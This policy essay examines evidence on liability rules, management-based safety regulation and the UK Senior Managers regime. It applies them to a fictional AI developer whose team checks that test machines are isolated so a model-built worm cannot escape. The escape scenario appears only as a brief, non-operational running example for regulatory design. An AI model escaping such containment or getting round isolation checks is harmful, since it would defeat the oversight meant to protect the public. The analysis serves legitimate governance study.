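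Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to compare planes the law affected with younger ones it did not. Accidents fell among the planes whose makers were no longer liable. Tabarrok puts the reduction at about 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), up from 11% in the pair's 2008 working paper. The makers cannot have caused the drop, since they had built these planes long before the law changed. Accidents probably fell because pilots and owners took more care once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

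In the working paper, Helland and Tabarrok looked for signs of that extra care. Night flying, which is more dangerous, was already uncommon and fell by about two-thirds. Pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The share of planes in active use also fell by about 5%, so some of the improvement came from less flying.

Some of this evidence is weak. The figures on flying hours covered only two years after the law changed, and the fall in total hours was not statistically reliable. The data on seat belts and flight plans came from planes that had crashed, so to reduce bias the researchers looked separately at crashes that investigators blamed entirely on the weather. They also found about 15% fewer accidents among planes aged 19 than among planes aged 17, but that difference could have been due to chance.

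The study doesn't test whether liability makes manufacturers more careful, because its design depends on their efforts staying constant. An 18-year-old plane has already left the factory. The study does offer some evidence that liability affects manufacturers' willingness to stay in business. Cessna and Beech resumed production soon after the law passed, and Piper, which had gone bankrupt, returned to the market in 1995.

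When liability leads manufacturers to withdraw from a market, accidents can increase as a result. Nelson and Drews (2008) report in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that small-plane makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they attribute a 90% fall in sales of new small planes to this rise. Pilots kept flying old planes instead, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to home-built planes, which crash more often.

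This is weaker than the evidence from the 1994 law. Sales could have collapsed for other reasons in the same decade, which would also have made the fleet older. But it is plausible that when a careful company withdraws from a dangerous business, its customers turn to something less safe, so less activity may not mean less harm.

### Moving assets and risk out of reach

A company can also leave the danger as it is and arrange for someone else to bear the cost. The amounts at stake can be large. The US government sought $4.8 billion in clean-up claims from the chemical company Lyondell and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but Akey and Appel note that it recovered only a fraction after both went bankrupt.

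*Bestfoods* made it more attractive to keep a hazardous plant in a financially weak subsidiary. After the ruling, the share of affected subsidiaries with high-risk credit scores rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Akey and Appel suggest that parents may have left these subsidiaries with less money because the parents would no longer have to cover the shortfall. But clean-up costs from the extra pollution could also have hurt the subsidiaries' credit. Akey and Appel found no reliable increase in subsidiary closures.

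Selling the hazardous work has a similar result. Akey and Appel cite Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who argue that the risk of very large liabilities leads companies to divest stages of production. A small buyer may not have enough money to pay for an accident, and the original owner no longer has to pay for it.

Accident counts alone don't show how firms respond to liability. Alberini and Austin (2002) found that strict liability for polluters is associated with fewer environmental accidents. Companies may have taken more care, done less hazardous work, or passed that work to firms that appear less often in the records. The first two responses reduce the danger, but the third may not. To tell which occurred, researchers have to track the hazardous work as well as the company that used to do it.

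Akey and Appel checked whether parent companies had moved chemicals from plants in one region to plants in another, which would make pollution rise in one place and fall elsewhere. When they added up each parent's emissions of a chemical across all its plants, they still found an increase. This makes it unlikely that the parents had only moved the pollution around, though the check doesn't cover work they sold to other companies.

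A sale isn't always a way to evade liability, however. Ohlrogge suggests, according to NYU Law, that a liquidated company's plants often go to new owners willing to invest in cleaner equipment. Liability for old pollution can discourage such buyers. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Pollution* (2025), a 2002 US law made industrial land easier to sell by exempting buyers from earlier clean-up liabilities. A rule that keeps the original owner responsible but lets a better operator take over would avoid some of this conflict.

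### Why the results conflict

Pollution rose when polluters became less liable, but aircraft accidents fell when manufacturers became less liable. Much of the difference comes from whether the potential victims can help prevent the harm. A family living near a waste site can do very little about what the plant buries there, and the prospect of compensation won't make the family careless. A pilot can decide not to fly at night, so shifting losses from manufacturers to pilots gave pilots a reason to take more care. The owners of computers that an escaped worm might infect are somewhere in between, because they can install security updates but cannot check how Larkfield isolates its tests.

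In the bankruptcy studies of both *Bestfoods* and *Apex Oil*, the weakest companies responded most, which appears to contradict the theory that companies with few assets ignore liability. But each ruling changed how much a party with money stood to lose, not simply the damages that a nearly bankrupt company owed. That party was the parent in *Bestfoods* and the lenders in *Apex Oil*. Their exposure mattered because they could influence the company.

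A firm's response also depends on how much safety costs. The tank owners in Michigan could buy a better tank for less than it saved them in premiums. Akey and Appel cite Shapira and Zingales (2017), who argue that polluting companies know about their legal exposure but that it does not always deter them. A company may have calculated that the harmful choice is profitable even after damages.

In medicine, a precaution can also protect the defendant more than the victim. Helland and Tabarrok cite research by Kessler and McClellan showing that liability substantially increases defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that doctors order largely to avoid being sued. A study that counted tests would record more precaution, but patients might be no healthier. Similarly, if Larkfield's head of research collected signed assurances from her engineers, these would count as precautions but might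 not make anyone safer.

The effects are also moderate where liability worked as intended. Fuel leaks fell by a fifth, which is worthwhile but leaves most of them. None of these changes moved a company from no liability to full liability, so they cannot show how much a complete regime would achieve.

### Evidence from inside the firm

A lawmaker choosing between liability and governance duties would want to know whether companies reorganise when their liability changes. Most of these studies measured harm and then looked for physical changes that might explain it. They recorded much less about how companies made decisions.

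| Study | Change in liability | Harm measured | What the researchers observed about conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akey and Appel | Parents less exposed to subsidiaries' clean-up costs | Ground pollution up 5% to 9% | Fewer changes to equipment and production processes, with no clear drop in changes to operating practices |
| Ohlrogge, as NYU Law reports | Clean-up duties survive bankruptcy | Toxic releases down 12% to 30% | Safer disposal and stricter loan terms |
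| Chen and colleagues | Clean-up duties survive bankruptcy | Emissions of the relevant chemicals down | More steps to prevent pollution and dearer credit |
| Yin and colleagues | No change in liability, but insurance priced by risk | Fuel leaks down more than 20% | Tanks closed or replaced sooner |
| Helland and Tabarrok | Makers no longer liable for old planes | Accidents down 11% to 14% | Pilots' habits, but not makers' management |
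| Nelson and Drews | Makers' liability costs rose | Accident rate up 25% to 35% | Fewer sales and an older fleet |

Akey and Appel come closest to observing management. Their category of operating practices, which includes maintenance schedules, record keeping and procedures, showed no clear change when liability fell. Plants' efforts to improve how they managed their stocks of materials declined somewhat. Liability may affect spending on equipment more than it affects routines. Plants may also have kept up their record keeping because it is cheap and giving it up would save little, or because other laws required it. The data record only whether a plant reported a new improvement, so a plant could stop following its old procedures without appearing to change anything.

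None of the studies recorded whether boards set up safety committees, whether inspectors became independent of production managers, or whether anyone gained the power to stop work. Companies may have made these changes. When a plant replaces its equipment sooner, some decision must have changed, and someone may have had to argue for it. But the finance department could also have entered a higher cost for pollution in its usual calculations, with no change in who decides or who checks.

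There is better evidence that a company's existing governance affects how it responds. Among listed parents in the *Bestfoods* study, the increase in pollution came mainly from those whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile. Such executives gain a lot if a gamble succeeds and lose less if it fails. Akey and Appel urge caution about this result because, within these groups, the plants that gained protection also differed in several other ways from those that did not. In *Growing Out of Trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) similarly link companies' responses to liability risk to outside pressure on managers and to managers' shareholdings. They conclude that governance matters most when a company faces a large potential loss. The same liability law could therefore lead Larkfield to fund the isolation team or to look for a subsidiary to hold the risk, depending on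 how Larkfield pays its executives and who can overrule them.

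## How do firms respond when the law tells them to manage risk?

Management-based regulation directly governs how companies make decisions about risk. It requires a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and usually follow that plan, but it does not prescribe the technical measures. American regulators have applied this approach to chemical plants, slaughterhouses and ordinary workplaces since the early 1990s, and researchers have measured some of the results.

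### What the rules require

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares rules that require firms to plan for risk with two more familiar approaches. A regulator can tell a factory to install a particular filter, or it can limit how much pollution leaves the chimney. A planning rule applies earlier, when managers work out what could go wrong and what they will do about it.

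Food safety is their most detailed example. Inspectors in American meat plants used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant must go through its production process stage by stage and list the ways food could become contaminated. It then identifies the points where it can remove or reduce each hazard and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature.

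The plan must also state how often staff will check each limit and what they will do if they find a breach. They have to find the cause, prevent another breach and keep the affected food off the market. The plant keeps records of all this for inspectors. It does not need approval before using its plan, but it breaks the law if the plan turns out to be inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

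The rule for chemical plants followed a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed more than 2,000 people. Since 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required companies that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process. They must also write procedures for normal operation and emergencies, certify them every year and audit their own compliance every three years.

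A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is much looser. It requires companies to study how they could use fewer of these chemicals and to write a plan, but they do not have to carry out the plan.

| Rule | Must the company follow its plan? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| HACCP for meat and poultry | Yes | Federal inspectors, who are always on site |
| HACCP for fish | Yes | Federal inspectors, about once a year |
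| OSHA's rule for chemical processes | Yes | The company's own audits, and government inspectors |
| Massachusetts toxics law | No | A state-authorised planner whom the company chooses and pays |

### Why regulators leave the measures to companies

Rules that prescribe equipment work well if companies are similar and their technology changes slowly, while rules that limit results work well if officials can measure those results cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer argue that rules requiring companies to plan are most useful when neither condition holds.

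Food and chemicals fit that description. A plant may have to ship fresh meat before its test results arrive. No test can establish that a company handles chemicals safely, and serious accidents are too rare to measure safety by. OSHA's rule covers more than 25,000 sites, from oil refineries to sewage works, so a single list of precautions would suit few of them. Companies know their own equipment and staff, and can often foresee failures that an inspector would miss.

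However, the same conditions make a planning rule hard to enforce. An official who does not know which precautions a plant needs will struggle to notice when its plan omits one. Regulators can make the requirements more specific. Massachusetts requires little more than a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists eight matters that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, including startup and emergency shutdown. Compliance with the longer list is easier to check, but the company has less room to adapt its precautions to its own plant.

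### When a company has a reason to plan honestly

Coglianese and Lazer treat the company's choice as a two-stage calculation. The company first decides whether to study its risks and then, once it knows the findings, whether to act.

Suppose a study of a factory's waste has a 10% chance of finding a change that would save the firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so if the study costs $60,000, the firm will commission it without legal pressure. But suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator would make the firm fix at a cost of $2 million. The study now has an expected loss of $100,000 before its own cost, so the firm would prefer not to commission it.

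A duty to act on known risks can therefore discourage companies from finding any. Arlen and Kraakman found a similar problem with liability, which can punish a company for monitoring its staff. Legislators can solve part of the problem by requiring the study as well. In this example, an honest study leaves the factory $160,000 worse off on average, so the expected penalty for skipping it has to be more than $160,000.

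Even then, the factory could do a superficial study and leave out the expensive hazard. Regulators let companies do the planning because companies know about dangers that outsiders can't see, but those are also the dangers a company can leave out of its plan with the least risk of being caught.

Massachusetts avoids this difficulty by relying on plans that save companies money. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of their planned projects. But the companies could choose the profitable projects and ignore the rest. The isolation team at Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, would probably not pay for itself, so a law that required only a written plan would be unlikely to get it funded.

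### Toxic releases under state planning laws

Fourteen American states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states as a natural experiment and followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Bennear compared changes in releases rather than totals, because states with the rules already had lower releases before adopting them and comparing totals would have overstated the rules' effect. Plants subject to the rules reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their operations to produce less waste.

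However, the states chose whether to adopt these rules, and a state worried about pollution may also put pressure on its factories in other ways. In Massachusetts, companies' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and their emissions fell by 87%. The state attributed part of this decline to its planning law. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, including some without a comparable law.

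*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* covers a wider range of state pollution-prevention programmes, some of them voluntary, and estimates an overall reduction in releases of about 12%. The reduction was 24% in states that adopted their programmes early and 5% in those that adopted them late. The early states may have had more determined officials, or plants in the late states may have already made the cheapest improvements before their programmes began.

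If the second explanation is right, the benefits of a planning law may shrink over time. A company's first plan may uncover leaking valves and wasted solvent that nobody had looked for, but later plans will probably find less, and the remaining improvements will cost more. An initial fall in pollution is therefore weak evidence that companies will keep improving.

### California's injury prevention programmes

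Since July 1991, California has required every employer to have a written injury prevention programme. Employers must look for hazards and correct them, train their workers, and investigate injuries.

*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012) used two methods to test whether the program worked. It compared past injury records between workplaces that complied and workplaces that did not. It also examined whether injuries fell after inspectors cited a workplace for a violation.

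Mendeloff told Insurance Journal (2012) that workplaces lacking only the written document did not have worse injury records. Records were worse at workplaces that had broken the more specific requirements, such as the requirement to train workers. An employer without the document might still run a safe workshop, especially a small one where the owner is on site every day.

The second test gave similar results. After inspectors cited employers for failing to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries, their injury rates fell by more than 20% on average over the next two years. That is about one injury fewer each year at a workplace with 100 employees, according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012). A citation only for lacking the document had no such effect.

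Inspectors found specific failures in only about 5% of inspections. In another 20%, they cited the employer only for not having a written programme, with an average penalty of $150. Mendeloff thinks the programme achieved little mainly because inspectors often read the document without investigating further. They could have asked workers what training they had received, or a manager why the programme had failed to prevent a recent injury.

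The penalties also did little to persuade employers to comply before their first inspection. The share of first inspections that found a violation was the same in 2007 as in 1993. *RAND Finds I2P2 Works in California, When It's Enforced* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) reports that the chance of an inspection almost halved over roughly the same period. Employers usually complied after a citation, but most had no reason to expect one. Mendeloff and colleagues found no evidence that the programme had reduced workplace deaths across the state.

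There are reasons to be cautious about the 20% figure. Accidents prompt many inspections, and injuries often fall after an unusually bad year with or without an inspection. Injuries also fell after inspections that no accident had prompted, which makes this explanation less likely. But a separate set of injury reports, which employers file for workers' compensation, showed no effect. It is also hard to separate the effect of better training from the effect of the citation itself, which may have shocked managers into being more careful about everything.

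### Randomly chosen inspections

A study from the same state addresses some of these doubts. California's safety agency randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared these workplaces with similar, eligible ones that the agency did not select. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales.

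The agency chose inspection sites at random rather than in response to bad accidents, which makes the study the strongest available evidence that inspections reduce harm. But inspectors also looked for particular hazards, such as unguarded machines, so the study does not isolate the effect of the planning rule. A planning rule without inspections might achieve much less.

### Food plants with inadequate plans

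Inspectors also have to understand what they are reading. At American fish processors, a Food and Drug Administration inspector came about once a year and examined a single product line. On about half of these visits, that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. After three years of HACCP, most processors still had plans that broke the rules.

Meat plants always had inspectors on site, but compliance was not obviously better. Coglianese and Lazer describe a government audit that found these inspectors could check whether a plant was following its plan but could not judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review every plan in their areas. When specialists examined 47 plants in depth, they found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had not fully analysed their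 hazards. The 47 plants were fewer than 1% of the total, so the rate elsewhere may have been different.

Yet food became safer over the same period. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven main types of bacteria the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) cite a later study by Minor and Parrett (2017) that also links HACCP to fewer illnesses, but they add that this kind of regulation never guarantees good results.

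Even a poor plan can make meat safer, because an incomplete analysis can still lead a plant to find and fix a refrigerator that is too warm. But the Department of Agriculture had also set limits on salmonella and *E. coli* and tested samples from the plants, so a manager could write a poor plan and still work hard to pass the test. We cannot tell from the national figures how much of the improvement came from the plans and how much from the limits and testing.

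The evidence on chemical accidents is even weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA adopted its rule only in 1992.

### Company accounts and bank losses

Congress took a similar approach to financial reporting in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires managers to assess the controls meant to keep the company's accounts accurate. At larger companies, an outside auditor must examine those controls too.

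*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies with just over and just under $75 million worth of shares in public hands. The two groups were otherwise much alike, but the smaller companies were given more time to comply. Those that had to comply first paid considerably more for their audits. They also reported their earnings more conservatively, so the rule seems to have affected the accounts as well as the paperwork. Complying reduced the market value of these small companies, which suggests that investors thought the costs were larger than the benefits.

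Iliev's result is weak evidence about companies the size of a frontier AI developer, because a large company can spread the cost of documenting its controls over far more revenue. It does show that a governance duty can change behaviour and still cost shareholders more than they gain. Accounting rules are meant partly to protect shareholders, so shareholders' losses count against those rules. If Larkfield's isolation team prevented an escape, most of the benefit would go to outsiders, so a fall in Larkfield's share price would not count against a safety rule in the same way.

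Research on banks gives a better idea of what effective risk management looks like. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American banks on how strong and independent their risk managers were. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive and earned a salary close to the chief executive's. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares performed better.

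This was an observational study, and no law had determined which banks had strong risk managers. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the officer would deserve little of the credit. A law requiring a reckless bank to appoint someone with the same title and salary might have a very different result.

### Why companies adopt programmes for show

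Krawiec (2003) explains in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that American courts and prosecutors often treat a company more leniently if it had a programme to prevent the kind of wrongdoing that occurred. They can easily see whether the company had a code of conduct, a training course and a compliance officer, but have much more difficulty telling whether any of these influenced what employees did.

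A company can therefore get most of the legal benefit from the visible parts of a compliance programme alone. Krawiec argues that, as a result, companies commit more wrongdoing than they would if the law simply held them responsible for it, and spend a lot of money on programmes that may achieve nothing. Lawyers and consultants who sell compliance programmes have an interest in telling companies and courts that the programmes are necessary.

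Krawiec's argument is strongest when officials cannot observe the behaviour that a programme is meant to change. It is less persuasive about workplace injuries, where the California evidence suggests that some of the required steps help. It also doesn't imply that managers are cynical, since a head of safety may sincerely believe in an untested training course.

Sensible safety requirements can have little effect when firms ignore them. Pennsylvania, for example, certified companies' safety committees under a voluntary programme. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010) found that injury rates fell no faster at participating companies than at others. Companies that trained their committee members, as the programme required, had fewer injuries, but so many companies ignored this and other requirements that the programme had no detectable effect overall.

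The companies that trained their committee members may also have been more careful in other ways. Even so, the result should worry anyone who wants to require AI developers to have a risk committee. A regulator can confirm within minutes that a committee exists, but needs much longer to find out whether its members understand what they are told.

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that look for their own environmental violations, report them and correct them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which facilities followed through after committing to police their own compliance in this way. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

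So close supervision helped, but promises companies made to get out of immediate trouble helped less. This is a problem for lawmakers, because the companies that most need to change their habits are the least likely to do so on their own. A rule that relies on a company's own plan will probably work best at companies that were already fairly responsible.

### Boeing's delegated checks

The Boeing 737 MAX had to pass many mandatory safety checks before it could carry passengers. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The crashes led shareholders to sue Boeing's directors.

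The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of checking new aircraft on its behalf. These employees are supposed to protect the public interest, but at Boeing they depended on the company for their pay and careers.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's investigation, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, activated by mistake. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. An international panel that the FAA convened also found signs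 of such pressure.

According to the committee, FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected. In one dispute, unrelated to the crashes, specialists raised written concerns about whether the MAX's rudder cables had enough protection from engine debris, but managers sided with Boeing.

Boeing's representatives had formal authority to withhold approval, but using it could delay an aircraft the company was relying on, and the representative would then have to keep working for the managers who had to answer for the delay. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who becomes a representative and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with representatives' work.

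A single case cannot show that delegation usually fails. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, during which flying became much safer, and it could not easily have hired enough engineers to replace them. But the case shows that a required check does little good if the people doing it can't safely report bad news. Larkfield's isolation team would be in much the same position if it reported to the head of research, who could overrule it in the week before a release without anyone outside her department having to know.

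### Inspection, authority, measurement and commitment

The evidence for inspection is the strongest, because it includes a randomised study. But inspectors have to do more than confirm that a document exists. California's inspectors rarely looked beyond the document, and meat-plant inspectors were not trained to judge it. Inspectors who understand the work and question the staff are expensive, though less of a burden when there are only a few companies to visit.

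How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking. Coglianese and Lazer observe that an annual visit is enough to confirm that a company has bought an expensive refrigerator, but a plant may clean its work surfaces only when somebody is watching. Checking that test machines are isolated is more like cleaning, because Larkfield could do it perfectly on the day of the inspection and skip it before the next urgent test.

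Outside auditors would let officials cover more ground, but if the company pays them, the regulator has to check the auditors too.

Inspection works much better when results can be measured. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found that plants responded to fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Regular salmonella tests probably affected meat plants in a similar way. Officials have no comparable measure when the harm is a rare catastrophe. They can measure how often a company runs its checks or how quickly it fixes the faults it finds, but a company can improve those figures without becoming safer.

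Planning systems also depend on the company's records. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of the food-safety system HACCP who warned that companies have little reason not to falsify these records unless the law protects employees who report it. Whistleblower protection can therefore matter more in a planning system than under a pollution limit, where an official can check emissions with an instrument.

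The evidence on authority to stop work is thinner, consisting mainly of a correlation among banks and a detailed account of one manufacturer. Both suggest that a checker's independence depends on who sets their pay and who can reverse their decisions, not just on their title. A law can settle some of this by barring the head of research from overruling the isolation team, or by requiring that any decision to overrule it go to the board in writing.

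Managers' commitment probably matters a great deal, as the difference between Pennsylvania's trained and untrained committees suggests. But it is the hardest feature to require, because a law can make a chief executive attend a safety meeting without making her care about it. Lawmakers can try to substitute for commitment by holding managers personally accountable for failures. They can also have inspectors look for evidence of commitment in past decisions. At Larkfield, an inspector could ask about the last three tests the isolation team cancelled and what happened to the people who cancelled them.

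## What happens when named managers must answer personally?

The law can give managers a personal incentive to manage safety well, even though it cannot make them care about it. A personal accountability regime assigns parts of a business to named managers and lets a regulator penalise those who fail to take reasonable steps to control their part. Britain was among the first countries to adopt one, which it did for its banks in 2016.

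### Why penalise a manager when the company already pays?

If the head of research at Larkfield, the invented AI developer, cost the company money through carelessness, it would presumably discipline her. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state may still need to penalize such employees, because an employer can do little worse to an employee than dismiss her and withhold her pay. If that is too weak to make her careful, the state can use heavier penalties, including prison.

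Suppose she will earn a $3 million bonus if the next model comes out on time, and the team needed to check the isolation of test machines would delay the release. Without the team, an escape that costs Larkfield $2 billion is ten percentage points more likely. If it happened, she would be dismissed and lose $10 million in earnings and deferred pay. Refusing the team therefore costs her $1 million on average and earns her $3 million, while Larkfield's expected loss rises by $200 million.

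Suppose she would also go to prison after an escape, and would pay $40 million to avoid that. Refusing to fund the team would then cost her $5 million on average, so she would fund it. But if prosecutors convicted managers after only one escape in four, her average cost would fall to $2 million and she would refuse again. A severe penalty may therefore change very little if officials seldom impose it.

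Larkfield could solve this problem itself by changing the manager's bonus or letting someone else decide. It has less reason to do so when the possible harm exceeds what it owns, because it would not pay for most of the damage. A personal penalty can still work in that case. The manager's own wealth limits what a fine can take from her, but a ban from the industry also takes away her future earnings.

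Personal penalties can also make managers too cautious, or lead them to demand higher pay for taking the risk. The theory does not establish how large these effects are.

### How the British regime works

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, introduced in response, has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, run it together.

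The rules define senior management functions, which include executive posts, such as chief executive, head of finance and head of operations, and oversight posts, such as chair of the board's risk committee. A firm must satisfy itself that a candidate is honest and competent, then get a regulator's approval. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that the PRA interviewed about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected one. But in the year to September 2020, it received 1,360 applications and firms withdrew 98.

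Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out what she answers for. Some duties come with the post. The firm must share out others among its senior managers, including responsibility for whistleblowing and outsourcing. It also draws up a map of how the responsibilities fit together, so that a regulator can see whether anything important is unassigned.

Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the rules. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against her if it proves that she did not do what someone in her position reasonably should have done. Parliament first planned to make managers prove their innocence, but dropped the idea before the regime began. A manager may delegate work if she arranges the delegation properly and monitors it.

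The regulators can fine her without limit, censure her publicly, suspend her or bar her from the industry. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail commits a separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Other rules make banks defer part of senior staff's bonuses, so there is still something to withhold when a problem comes to light years later.

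The regime's certification rules cover people below this level who could do serious damage. Their employer must certify every year that they are fit for the job. Before hiring a senior manager or one of these staff, a firm must ask previous employers for references covering six years, which makes it harder for someone to hide a bad record by changing firms.

### What the regulator's evaluation found

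In early 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary questionnaire to 140 of the banks and insurers it supervises, and 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% said it had improved their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the sample was less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions the PRA regulates, and asks whether its optimism is premature. I think the sample size matters less than the fact that firms were telling their own regulator how well its rules worked. A firm that reported no improvement might have invited questions about its compliance. The PRA advises some caution for this reason.

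The survey's answers about particular arrangements are more informative. Of the firms, 94% said the regime had improved handovers between managers and 79% said it had made the board's responsibilities clearer, but only 47% reported better whistleblowing procedures. These are changes in who knows what and who decides, which the studies of liability hardly recorded. The survey does not show whether these changes led to better decisions.

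An independent survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because most of them were not judging themselves. However, the survey had no comparison group, and it covered a wider range of employees by 2019.

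Other records suggest that firms rarely used the regime to punish anyone. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports, although firms had around 7,850 senior management posts. Between 2014 and 2018, banks and insurers reported nearly 400 serious incidents for which they cut someone's bonus, but the PRA could not show that the regime had added to these cuts.

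Supervisors seem to have found the regime most useful in everyday work. About 70% said it had helped them hold individuals to account. When they found a problem, they increasingly asked the bank to name the senior manager who would fix it. Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, said in 2018 that supervisors would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". This works only if the regulator knows the firm well enough to find problems before an accident. A law that gave an AI regulator the power to fine managers, but no staff to visit developers, would miss much of this benefit.

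The evaluation did not compare banks' risk-taking or losses before and after 2016. That comparison would be difficult because British banks also had to hold more capital and separate their high-street business from investment banking. The regime applied to insurers and other firms later, so researchers could compare early and late groups, although banks and insurers differ in many other ways.

### Investigations and penalties

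The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, when 16 were still open. Most of the finished cases concerned older rules, because such investigations take years. The count excludes investigations by the FCA alone, and an investigation is not a finding of guilt.

In 2018, UK regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. If Larkfield's chief executive tried to find out which engineer had complained to the board, a regulator with a similar rule could penalise him before any worm escaped.

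The other case began in 2018, when TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the supplier that ran the system. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough.

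This should reassure anyone who fears that Larkfield's head of research would only collect signed assurances from her engineers, because a regulator can treat a signature as inadequate if the manager had reason to question it. But the fine came five years after the failure and was probably small compared with a senior technology executive's earnings. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time, so a manager might give little weight to a similar penalty.

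### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The British government has since tried to make the regime less burdensome. HM Treasury said in 2025 that the regime had improved standards and accountability but imposed administrative costs and friction. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) aims to halve that burden.

The regulators published their first set of changes on 22 April 2026, and most took effect two days later. A firm used to have 12 weeks to get approval for someone covering an unexpected vacancy. It now has 12 weeks to apply, and that person can stay in the post until the regulator decides. The conduct rules for senior managers also apply to people holding a post temporarily, as HFW (2026) notes. Firms may also take up to six months to report changes to statements of responsibilities, according to Chambers (2026).

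The government also plans to shorten the deadline for approving senior managers from three months to two. This may change little, since the PRA already decides 98% of applications within two months, according to the FCA (2026). A larger second phase of reform would replace the certification rules for less senior staff with something lighter. This requires Parliament to amend the underlying statute, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026).

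The changes keep the central requirement that a named manager answer for a defined area, and most of them concern forms, checks and deadlines. But the six-month allowance would work badly for an AI developer, because responsibilities could move between teams and a model could go from training to release before the regulator heard about it.

### What counts as a reasonable step when AI makes the decision?

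Before these reforms, the regulators considered making one senior manager at each firm separately responsible for AI, but most of the feedback opposed this. As a result, Noon (2026) explains in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, whoever runs retail lending also answers for the AI used there, even if their job description hasn't changed.

In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a report by its executive director Sheldon Mills on how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. The report describes five degrees of autonomy. At the lowest, a person uses AI as a tool. At the next two, AI plans alongside people or recommends what they should do. At the two highest, a person approves actions AI has prepared or only monitors AI as it acts within set limits.

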